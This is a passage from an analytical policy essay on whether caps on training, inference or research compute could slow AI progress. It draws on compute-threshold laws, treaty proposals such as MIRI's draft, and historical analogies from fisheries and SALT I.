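The loop matters for pacing because it lets companies use inference to train new models. The philosopher Toby Ord earlier suggested, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, that ten times as much inference on a task often helps as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences depend on whether companies use inference mainly to serve customers or to train new models. If they use it to serve customers, better performance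 costs more every time someone uses the model. If they use it in training, they pay for it once, and every later use of the new model benefits.

So far there is only circumstantial evidence that companies have got this loop to work broadly. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. Small models are cheap to run, which would suit a company that planned to generate a lot of training data. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a given score has also fallen by a factor of about 73 a year at the median, though other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. We would expect both trends if companies simply wanted to serve customers cheaply, so they don't show whether the loop is running.

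### What a halt to data centres would leave alone

Some of these substitutions need no new buildings, which is a problem for proposals to stop data centre construction. One writer who broadly supports such moratoriums describes an AI system's capability as a stack of layers. The bottom layers are pre-training, post-training and inference, which all take a lot of compute. The next layers are the harness and the instructions and reference material that the model receives. The top layer is the outside world, which is gradually adapting to AI by offering data and services in forms that models can use directly.

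A moratorium would slow the growth of the bottom three layers. The upper ones consist mostly of text, ordinary code and ideas, and a small team can work on them with an existing model. For example, the team can improve the system without changing the model by writing a better test of its output. Suppose a model does a job correctly half the time, and a reliable test catches every failure. If the attempts are independent, allowing a second one raises the success rate to 75% for at most twice the compute, and a third raises it to 87.5%.

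This argument may have limits, as its author acknowledges. The biggest gains may come first, as they perhaps did when people learned to write better prompts. In that case, the upper layers might make a fixed model two or three times as capable in practice, but not ten times. Testing harnesses and running many AI agents also use a lot of inference, which a moratorium would make scarcer. And teams of agents may not work well together until the models are smarter, which would require the training that the moratorium slows.

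The most important of these doubts is probably that inference needs chips too. A rule that limits only training runs lets a company move its chips from training to inference. A halt to new data centres limits total computing power, so a company that uses more of it for inference on one project has less for customers, experiments or the next training run. The limit wouldn't constrain companies straight away, because existing data centres are large enough to train at least another generation of models. The argument for substitution is therefore a convincing reason to expect progress to continue under a moratorium, but a much weaker reason to expect it to continue at the same speed.

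### Where substitution runs out

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) goes further than the stack argument. It calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", because capability can also come from inference and from software around the model. That is fair if "determines" means that nothing else matters. But in Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute still did better at any given number of inference tokens, and in every half-year of releases, extra tokens stopped helping beyond some point.

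Even before that point, each further gain takes more compute than the last. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a pattern that experimenters had already noticed, in which accuracy rises by a constant amount each time inference compute is multiplied by a constant factor. If going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds five percentage points, the next five points take another 90 units, and the five after that take another 900. Epoch AI says in *Train once, deploy many* that the trade-off between training and inference works only within a limited range, often a few factors of ten.

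Extra attempts also help only if the model has some chance of succeeding. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will probably solve it within a few hundred tries, provided that it can recognise the right answer. Extra attempts also can't make up for missing knowledge, which is why Villalobos and Atkinson's usual exchange rate excludes tasks that depend on specific facts. More data can't always make up for a student model's small size. Ruiloba Portilla cites research by Huang and colleagues, who found that models below a certain size can't learn rare and complex tasks even from unlimited data, because common tasks take up their limited capacity.

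The Hex agents provide an unusually clear example because perfect play exists in Hex, so Villalobos and Atkinson could see how close each agent came to it. When the agents played badly, about 40 times as much search could replace a tenfold increase in training. As they got closer to perfect play, search and training could substitute for each other less, and at perfect play they couldn't at all, so an agent needed a certain minimum of both.

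Combining techniques helps only up to a point. In 2023, a single technique could typically cut training or inference compute by a factor of about ten. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that a combination might cut it by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but that combining more than two would usually add little because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other. They also pointed out that the remaining savings depend on what companies already do. The models of 2023 used little compute per answer, which left plenty of room to increase it. Today's reasoning models already use more, so less room remains. A company that lost nine-tenths of its training compute in 2026 might therefore gain less from extra inference than the 2023 figures imply.

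These limits may arise partly because the stages do different jobs. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pre-training gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it. On this view, the later stages can't make up for something the model never learned. Raschka's evidence is an OpenAI chart of how well its models predicted unseen code before any post-training. The predictions kept improving from GPT-3.5 through GPT-6.2 Astra. The chart gives dates instead of training compute, so the gains may have come from larger runs, better data or better methods. Still, OpenAI kept improving pre-training during two years when reasoning and agents got most of the attention.

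In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws based on the scale of pre-training would become less effective if pre-training stopped improving models while progress continued by other routes. At the time, several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large training runs. GPT-5 soon showed that other routes could produce progress, but pre-training also continued to improve models, and companies now use both.

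The limits on substitution change over time. In most of Ruiloba Portilla's tests, newer models could use more tokens before their scores levelled off. Inference is also getting cheaper, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues, against Ord, that the expense might therefore not last. If costs kept falling 73-fold a year, then after about seven months a company that needed 14 times as much inference to make up for lost training would pay no more than it did originally. Costs might fall more slowly under a rule, though, because part of the decline comes from newer and better-trained models, which the rule would delay.

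### Fishing boats and missile launchers

Fisheries regulators have dealt with this kind of substitution for decades. In 1979, Canada limited the number of boats that could fish for halibut off British Columbia to 435 by licence. The boats still competed for shares of the same total catch, so owners added crew and gear to catch fish faster. To keep the total catch down, the government had to keep shortening the season, from 65 days in 1980 to six in 1990 (Grafton, Squires and Fox, *Private Property and Economic Efficiency*, 2000). In 1991, it gave each boat its own share of the catch, so owners no longer had a reason to race for fish.

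Getting around a limit can reduce efficiency. In Australia, regulators restricted the size and engine power of boats in the banana prawn fishery. Kompas, Che and Grafton (2004), in *Technical efficiency effects of input controls*, found that operators used more of the inputs that the rules didn't cover, which made their boats less efficient. This substitution weakened the rule, but the fleet was still less productive than it would have been with a free choice of equipment. An AI company that relied on inference because it couldn't train a larger model might lose efficiency in a similar way.

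The comparison with fishing fails partly because AI improves much faster. *On the creeping increase of vessels' fishing power* (Palomares and Pauly, 2019) estimates that technology makes fishing boats about 2% more powerful each year, so their power doubles in about 35 years. AI methods improve several-fold in one year, so a regulator who adjusted a limit once a decade would act far too late. AI models also help to build their successors, which boats don't. Finally, Canada could switch from limiting boats to limiting fish because anyone can weigh a catch, but nobody has an equally good way to measure AI capability.

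When the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers in 1972, they could foresee that either side might put more warheads on each missile instead. In the Interim Agreement, part of SALT I, they promised not to start building any more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and they also limited missile launchers on submarines. Launchers were practical to limit because satellites could count them, while the number of warheads inside a missile was much harder to see from space. The agreement set no limit on warheads, and Article IV expressly allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles.

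Both the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile. By 1975 the United States had put 550 Minuteman III missiles into existing silos. Each could carry three warheads and send them to separate targets, so silos that had held 550 warheads could now hold 1,650. The Soviet Union began to deploy missiles with multiple warheads in the mid-1970s, and some carried six or more. The freeze on launchers held, but it did little to limit how many targets each side could destroy.

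The United States would probably have built many of those warheads without the freeze. It had tested missiles with multiple warheads in 1968 and begun to deploy them in 1970, two years before the agreement. The weight a missile could lift also limited how many warheads it could carry. In 1979 the two governments negotiated a cap on the number of warheads per missile in SALT II, which the United States never ratified. They could write that cap because they knew exactly which quantity the earlier agreement had left uncapped. But an AI company can shift its effort between inference, post-training, data and software, and the best substitute may be a method that nobody has invented when the rule is written.

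## Can a cap on training compute hold the pace, and would adding inference help?

Training compute appeals to regulators because outsiders can count it, as they could count missile launchers in 1972. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, partly because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because a frontier training run takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. It is excludable because a government can keep chips away from somebody, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model. It is quantifiable because chips perform operations at a known rate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about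 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Multiplying that by the number of chips gives the total for a training run of that length.

The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of those chips. A government trying to locate the chips can therefore start with a handful of firms.

Heim and Koessler add that a company can estimate how much compute a training run will take before it starts, so a regulator can act before the model exists. Nobody can test the model's capabilities until it has been trained.

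Compute therefore does well on two of the tests for what a rule should target, because outsiders can observe it and lawmakers can write it into law. But none of the four properties concerns whether other inputs can substitute for compute. Sastry and 18 colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress among the possible uses of compute policy, and algorithmic progress among the things that could defeat such policy. They disagreed about which uses would be desirable.

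### The thresholds already in law

Several laws already set a threshold for training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires them to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. Its amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers with more than $500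 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Law | Threshold | Compute that counts | Status in December 2026 |
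|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and similar work before release | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | The same as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open |

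A federal order from 2023 also required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations, but the US government has revoked it. Illinois has a frontier AI law that takes effect in 2027.

The third column of the table matters because companies now do so much training after pre-training. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised against counting post-training compute. They argued that the research linking compute to performance was about pre-training, that fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute, and that keeping a running total would be impractical because many developers fine-tune the same model. The second reason is much weaker now that companies have scaled up reinforcement learning enormously, and lawmakers were right to count post-training. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) confirms that the California total includes the original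 run and whatever the developer adds later, so a company can't stay under 10^26 by splitting the training into stages.

As first signed, the RAISE Act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The amended definition doesn't mention distillation, so a company might train a student model on a frontier model's answers and count only the compute used to train the student.

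These numbers are thresholds, not caps, so a company may train a model with 10^28 operations in California as long as it files the required paperwork. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Such fines might persuade a company to file a report on time, but they wouldn't deter one that spends billions on training from exceeding a cap.

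Heim and Koessler think thresholds should work this way. They call training compute an "initial filter" that picks out the models that deserve a closer look. Capability tests and risk assessments then help determine what the developer has to do. They wrote partly in reply to the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who argued that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds could soon be obsolete. As Ansari summarises her argument, the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, risk does not rise steadily with compute, and training compute leaves out what people do with a model after training. Heim and Koessler answered that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds are for.

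They are probably right about filters, but Hooker's objection is much stronger against a cap. If a filter catches a harmless model, its developer writes some unnecessary reports, whereas a cap would have stopped the developer from training it. If a dangerous model falls below a filter's threshold, other rules may still catch it, but a pacing rule that consists only of a cap has no other rules that could.

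A cap also gives companies a much stronger reason to find substitutes for training compute. Heim and Koessler consider training compute hard to get around, because a developer who uses less of it will generally get a weaker model. That view is reasonable when staying below a threshold only saves a company some paperwork, but under a cap the company has to find another way to improve its models or stop improving them.

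Filters and caps may need to move in opposite directions. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26 in April 2025, and warned that both numbers could grow quickly. A regulator with a fixed filter will eventually have to supervise many models that are no longer near the frontier, which is a reason to raise the threshold. A cap has to come down over time to hold capability at the same level.

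### Three proposals for a real cap

The oldest of the three main proposals would let training runs keep growing, but more slowly. In *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, Nardo (2023) suggested that humanity limit the growth of training runs to 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) a year until 2050, which is 58% a year, or a hundredfold every decade. At the time, training runs were growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.

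Nardo based this on the target of limiting global warming to 2°C, which gave governments a goal to agree on before they agreed on policies. Nardo likewise offered no policy for reaching the compute target. The schedule starts from 10^24 operations in 2022, an early date chosen so that the limit wouldn't depend on the size of the largest model on the day of the negotiation. Otherwise, anyone who wanted a looser limit would have a reason to stall.

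Because the schedule has a fixed starting date, its limits are now far below the compute used in frontier training runs. It allows 6.3 × 10^24 operations in 2026 and doesn't reach 10^27 until 2037. If the guess of 10^27 for Anthropic's Mythos models is about right, they took roughly 160 times as much as the schedule allows for 2026. Adopting it today would therefore stop the growth of training runs for more than a decade. One commenter raised a similar objection in 2023, when GPT-4 had already exceeded the limit, saying that everyone without a GPT-4 would have to accept second place until 2029.

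The strictest of the proposals is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a halt that might last for decades. The draft divides training into bands:

- Above 10^24 operations, no new training runs.
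- Above 10^23, no further training of models that existed before the treaty.
- From 10^22 up to these limits, training only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and only with techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10^22, no permission needed.

The separate limit for older models exists because developers have already published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them. Nobody can recall those weights, but a treaty can forbid large modifications to them.

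Under the draft, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored site. At full speed, 16 of these chips take about a week to do 10^22 operations, so someone trying to cheat with a cluster that size would need about two years to reach 10^24. The draft counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so that a company can't shrink its total on paper by switching number formats.

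Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they limit training compute instead. They set the cap slightly below the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, to allow for better algorithms. Their precedent for a limit below the current maximum is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped dozens of warships. Their treaty is less strict in one way, because people could keep using existing models.

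Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, proposes two caps in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. The first would prohibit any AI output that took more than 10^27 operations in total, which would mostly limit training. The second would prohibit any system that runs faster than 10^20 operations a second, which would limit inference.

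In the essay's *Appendixes*, a model's total compute includes every computation that could have changed it. The total for a fine-tuned model includes the original model's compute plus the fine-tuning. The total for a distilled model includes its teacher's training compute as well as its own. If an older model produced the training data, the compute used to generate that data counts too.

Suppose Heron took 6 × 10^26 operations to train, and its makers use another 3 × 10^26 to have it solve hard problems at length. They then train a successor from scratch on the solutions. Aguirre's rule would count all 9 × 10^26 towards the successor's total, leaving only 10^26 for its own training. In the MIRI draft, a training run includes only computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so generating the solutions wouldn't count towards the total, although inspectors could refuse to approve the method.

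Aguirre's count stops wherever a human has significantly changed the input, which leaves a gap. A company could pay people to edit Heron's solutions and then argue that the count should restart from zero. Without that cut-off, though, the count would never end, because much of the internet and much of the code that trains new models now contain text that AI helped to write.

When Aguirre proposed a cap of 10^27 operations, no training run had been that large. The cap would now limit what developers could train. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that the leading models of 2024 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that the largest site of 2026 could train a model with about 4 × 10^27.

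### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

Suppose a capability takes 10^27 operations today and the cap is 10^24. The capability becomes legal to build once better methods have cut the compute it needs by a factor of 1,000. If the requirement falls g-fold each year, the wait is:

years = log(compute needed today ÷ cap) / log(g)

Estimates of g run from about 3 to 60. A gap of 1,000 would take 6.3 years to close at the lowest estimate and 1.7 years at the highest. The first row of the table applies Aguirre's cap of 10^27 to a model that would use all of 2026's largest site, and the other two rows apply the MIRI cap of 10^24.

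| Compute needed today | Cap | Wait at 3-fold a year | At 10-fold | At 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 | 10^27 | 1.3 years | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10^27 | 10^24 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |
| 10^28 | 10^24 | 8.4 years | 4 years | 2.2 years |

The right column depends on the capability, because catching up with existing models is faster than advancing the frontier. Companies under a cap of 10^24 might get back to the level of a 10^27 model in 1.7 years at the fastest rate, 60-fold a year. For advancing beyond that to capabilities that would have taken 10^28, threefold a year may be more realistic. That would take another 2.1 years. The total of 3.8 years falls between the estimates in the 3-fold and 60-fold columns.

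All these numbers assume that algorithms keep improving at the old rate, but a cap might well slow that improvement. At the slower pace Forethought calculated for fixed compute, a 1,000-fold gain would take almost 11 years. The MIRI draft would slow progress further by restricting research. A growth limit like Nardo's would not slow progress in either way, because a company could still fill its data centres with experiments as long as each was small enough.

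On the other hand, developers might get better at small runs, which would shorten the wait. The formula also assumes that a tenfold gain in efficiency fully replaces a tenfold loss of compute, which is doubtful over a gap this wide. Without any limit on research, a cap of 10^24 would probably delay today's best capabilities by two to six years, though the delay could be much shorter or longer. If the cap were set just below the largest run companies could otherwise do, they might reach the same capability within it in only a few months.

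Monitoring also gets harder as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Scher and colleagues note that if it falls threefold each year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored must shrink at the same rate. An allowance of 16 H100s would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. If a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a dangerous model, limits on compute would be close to useless.

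Aguirre acknowledges that the limit may have to fall as algorithms improve, or that compute may stop mattering much, in which case governments would need rules based on risk or capability. In a footnote, he says that the compute image recognition systems need for the same performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year, and that at such a rate a compute limit for the most capable AI "would not be a useful one for very long". He also thinks a cap is too blunt to prevent powerful general AI unless it is quite low, so he adds licensing and strict liability.

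### How much delay does a growth limit buy?

Nardo's limit allows training compute to grow 1.58-fold each year. If algorithms also improve threefold each year, effective compute grows about 4.8-fold, three times the growth factor in the rule.

That is still slower than the 13.5-fold growth expected without a rule, when training compute grows 4.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the rule cuts the growth rate by about 40%, so a capability that was 12 months away would arrive after 20. The table repeats the calculation for faster algorithms and for a flat cap that freezes training runs at their present size. It assumes that capability depends only on effective compute and that both rules start from the current frontier rather than Nardo's 2022 figure.

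| Algorithmic progress | No rule | Growth limit of 58% a year | Flat cap at today's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 12 months | 20 months | 28 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 17 months | 20 months |
| 60-fold | 12 months | 15 months | 16 months |

If a capability is a year away, a complete freeze on the size of training runs would delay it by 4 to 16 months. This may be worth a lot if safety researchers use the time well. But the delay is smallest when algorithms are improving fastest, which is probably when governments would most want to slow AI progress.

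The legal limit would have to fall every year to hold growth in effective compute to 58% a year. If algorithmic progress were threefold a year, each year's limit would be 1.58/3, or 53%, of the previous one, a cut of almost half. If it were tenfold, the cut would be 84% a year. At the threefold rate, a limit that started at 10^27 would fall to about 10^26 in under four years. Companies would have to train each new generation of models with a fraction of the compute used for the last, while their data centres kept growing.

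Nardo anticipated this problem and suggested measuring a model's "effective training footprint", which multiplies the compute by the gain from any major algorithmic innovation. If a new method halves the compute needed, every operation that uses it counts double. In theory this solves the problem, because it limits effective compute directly.

The regulator would have to decide how much compute each innovation saves. The Transformer and some other innovations save a larger share in larger runs, so each size of run would need its own multiplier. The multipliers for the largest runs matter most, but the regulator would have to extrapolate them because few people can afford experiments at that scale. If the rule counted only major innovations, it would also miss small improvements. Companies would have a strong reason to keep their best methods secret.

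A more practical approach is to base the limit on test results. A commenter on Nardo's post proposed limiting how much scores on a basket of benchmarks could rise each year. Nardo compared this to measuring inflation, and guessed that it would be best to limit compute directly and use the basket to adjust the compute limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes a cap that regulators adjust when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous record.

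This is better than leaving the cap unchanged, but the adjustment always comes late. The regulator learns that a capability now takes less compute to reach only after somebody has trained a model that demonstrates it. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it triples during a six-month delay. The regulator could allow for the delay by setting the cap lower than the tests suggest. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin, though their reason is that the tests are imprecise.

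### What would a limit on inference add?

Counting rules can stop a company from hiding training compute in a second stage or a borrowed model, but not from using less training compute and letting the model run longer. Ansari cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four ways to build a frontier system below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller, already trained model, reusing components, expanding an existing model and using a lot of inference. A careful definition of training compute can cover the first three, but extra inference adds nothing to the training total.

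On most language tasks, 10 to 100 times as much inference can replace about a tenfold increase in training. If that ratio still holds, unrestricted inference covers one of the three factors of ten between 10^24 and 10^27. The wait in the earlier table then falls from 6.3 years to 4.2 at threefold algorithmic progress, and from 1.7 years to 1.1 at 60-fold. A limit on inference that blocked this route would therefore restore between seven months and two years of delay. It might restore more in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check many attempts. But the gain would happen only once, and the training cap would continue to weaken as before.

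Inference also matters because models can do AI research. Barnett points out that a model able to automate research could drive rapid algorithmic progress without anyone starting a large training run. The MIRI draft nonetheless lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues designed it to take effect before anyone had trained a model that was dangerous to run, and they warn that acting later would require controlling inference too, with more invasive measures. Since they wrote that in 2025, companies have come to rely heavily on AI for their own coding, so a treaty that left all inference unrestricted would probably be less effective now.

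Current law barely covers inference. The compute thresholds that Ansari reviews do not address it, although the EU counts compute used to generate synthetic data, which includes some of the inference that companies use for training.

Aguirre's limit of 10^20 operations a second shows how hard it is to choose a number. It is about the combined speed of 100,000 H100 chips running at full capacity. A model trained with 10^26 operations needs roughly 10^13 operations per token, so it could produce ten million tokens a second under the limit. No individual user would notice that limit. It also wouldn't do much to stop developers from substituting inference for training, since a research team could give its hardest problems thousands of times the usual compute and stay well within it. It would mainly restrain huge numbers of AI agents working together as one system, which fits his aim of preventing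 a runaway superintelligence.

The effect on everyone else depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre's main definition counts only the computation that could have influenced a given output, so two strangers' conversations are separate. He also offers an approximation, which is the total speed of the cluster doing the inference. By that measure, a popular model would hit the limit simply because it had many customers. If 100 million people shared ten million tokens a second equally, each would get about 8,600 tokens a day. That is enough for several long answers, but not for an agent that works on software all afternoon.

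A tighter limit on each task would block more substitution, but it would fall hardest on people with difficult problems, such as a mathematician who wants a model to work on a proof overnight. Users could also get around it by splitting a problem into parts and sending them from several accounts, unless somebody linked the accounts.

To make such connections, a regulator or cloud provider would have to watch what people do. With training, it can identify a few large customers who rent thousands of chips for months. Inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many sent by other programs, and Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs doesn't. His survey covers 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and 15 already have some commercial technology behind them. But they count as ready only if the company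 running the model cooperates and its users aren't especially skilled at evading controls. None of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

Inference hardware is also much easier to hide than training hardware. As Barnett explains, a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive, and no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. A strict limit on all inference would therefore mean monitoring small businesses and universities as well as a few giant data centres.

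Most of that surveillance would not help pace AI development, because someone who asks a model to plan a holiday or check a contract isn't bringing the next frontier model closer. Most of the inference that speeds up development is what AI companies use internally to write code, generate data and test ideas. A limit on that internal use would leave ordinary users alone and might free some chips to serve them.

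## Would limiting the compute companies spend on research slow progress?

Most of the compute that AI companies use internally never ends up in a model that anyone can buy. Before Heron's final training run, its makers would test ideas on small models, generate data and train versions that they later abandon. A cap on the size of training runs leaves this work alone, although most new methods come out of it. Some proposals therefore limit research compute, which means everything a company uses to develop models, from the smallest experiment to the final run. Felipe Calero, who posts as felipecalerof, calls such a limit "the closest to a speed brake one can achieve" in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*

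Calero puts final runs at about a tenth of research compute, but warns in a footnote that this rests mainly on a single estimate, by Epoch AI, of OpenAI's spending in 2024. According to press reports based on documents for investors, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute that year, plus $1 billion on research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the cost was spread over two years, for a total of $2 billion. It added this to the $3 billion because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research.

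Of that $5 billion, only about $500 million went to the final runs behind GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the other models OpenAI released around then. The $500 million figure is the least certain part of the estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates that the final run used between 40,000 chips for 90 days and 100,000 chips for 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The run would have cost $130 million using all the low figures and $1.2 billion using all the high ones.

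Final training runs seem to account for a minority of research compute spending at other companies too. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share spent on final runs at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models. The similarity probably isn't a coincidence, since OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either company. However, none of the accounts covers 2026, so they leave out GPT-6 Astra's record training run and the surge in AI agents working inside the companies.

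These figures are also shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. Final runs make up roughly a tenth to a quarter of research compute, and even at a quarter, a cap on them would leave most research compute uncovered.

### Floors for customers, or a cap on research

The AI Futures Project would limit compute for capabilities research indirectly, by setting minimums for other uses. In its main example, a company must use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities.

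The floors would be a drastic change for Anthropic. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) interprets the company's 2026 accounts as showing that at most 27% to 38% of its compute spending went to serving paying customers. Safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of that year. The floors would roughly double the customers' share and multiply the safety share several times. Anthropic could probably serve more customers, since it says demand has usually exceeded its capacity and that its compute is "a single, fungible pool". But it also warns investors that its infrastructure could end up poorly suited to its needs, which might happen to a cluster built for training.

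The AI Futures Project modelled what the floors would do if they took effect once AI could do all of a software engineer's work. It assumed that companies would use the whole 5% for capabilities, and that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% would. The rule slowed progress in the model, but most of the extra time came at fairly low levels of capability. The group considers this a serious drawback because it thinks extra time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with safety research.

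Calero would limit research compute directly, in three layers:

- A hard cap on how much compute each company may use for research and development in a year.
- A progressive tax on research compute just below the cap, which starts high enough to spare small companies.
- A separate cap on the size of any single training run.

The cap and the tax suit different kinds of harm. If exceeding some rate of progress could cause a catastrophe, a regulator wants certainty about how much compute companies use for research, and a cap provides it. Other harms grow gradually, as when institutions have too little time to adapt. For these, a tax lets companies keep their most valuable research and drop the rest, but it weakens over time because companies will pay more for compute as it becomes more useful to them. Calero would also reward safety work by raising the cap for a company that wins approval for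 a safety case, a structured argument that it can manage faster progress.

The cap on single runs exists because final runs use such a small part of total research compute. Suppose Heron's makers use 100 units of research compute a year, ten of them on the final run, and a new law limits them to 50. They could cancel their experiments, put all 50 units into one run and train a model with five times as much compute as before. That would damage their research in the long term but produce a much stronger model this year. A huge run is also harder to disguise than a thousand small experiments.

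Another important difference between the two proposals is whether the limit grows with a company's compute. The AI Futures Project would limit research to a share of that compute, so the permitted amount would grow whenever the company bought chips. Calero would limit the amount of research compute itself, although the limit could rise on a schedule.

### How much compute does a new method take?

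Either rule works only if researchers need a lot of compute to find better methods. The best evidence is Barnett's 2025 study of the techniques behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers had used, then found the paper that introduced each one. Where the paper gave enough detail, he calculated the total computation in its experiments and the combined speed of the chips that ran them.

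Many of the totals are tiny. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one modern H100. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible arithmetic. Most of these were faster ways to do the same calculation, so nobody had to train a whole model to check that they worked. But they often needed many chips at once. One technique for splitting a model across machines used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

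Barnett then examined which innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. About half would have been possible if the cap had equaled the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half if each research team had been limited to eight H100s. He concluded that "compute caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress", and that governments would have to combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

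The half of the innovations that would have fit under the GPT-2 limit are mostly the older ones, however. Of the eight innovations from 2024 on Barnett's list, seven would have exceeded the limit. Each took at least 6.6 × 10^22 operations, more than 1,600 times as many as the Transformer. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of arithmetic, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the amount of hardware grew about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 10^24 operations and 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times below what companies used to train frontier models in 2025.

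His method misses a lot of compute. It counts only the experiments that made it into a successful paper, so it leaves out failures, false starts and most later work to check that an idea still held up in larger models. It also leaves out whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have kept secret, and everything in post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened. This suggests the real requirements are higher. But the researchers weren't trying to save compute. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for ideas that need little compute to test.

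Counting innovations also treats them all as equally useful. A cap that blocked only the Transformer might have slowed progress far more than one that allowed it but blocked 18 minor refinements.

Barnett's caps are also far tighter than anything in the two proposals above. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Five per cent of that is $2.5 billion, which would rent more than 140,000 H100s for the year at $2 an hour each. A company with that much could afford the experiments behind any innovation on Barnett's list many times over. It would have to choose among ideas and struggle to test them at full scale, so the floors would probably slow research a good deal without coming close to stopping it.

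### Can researchers make up for lost compute?

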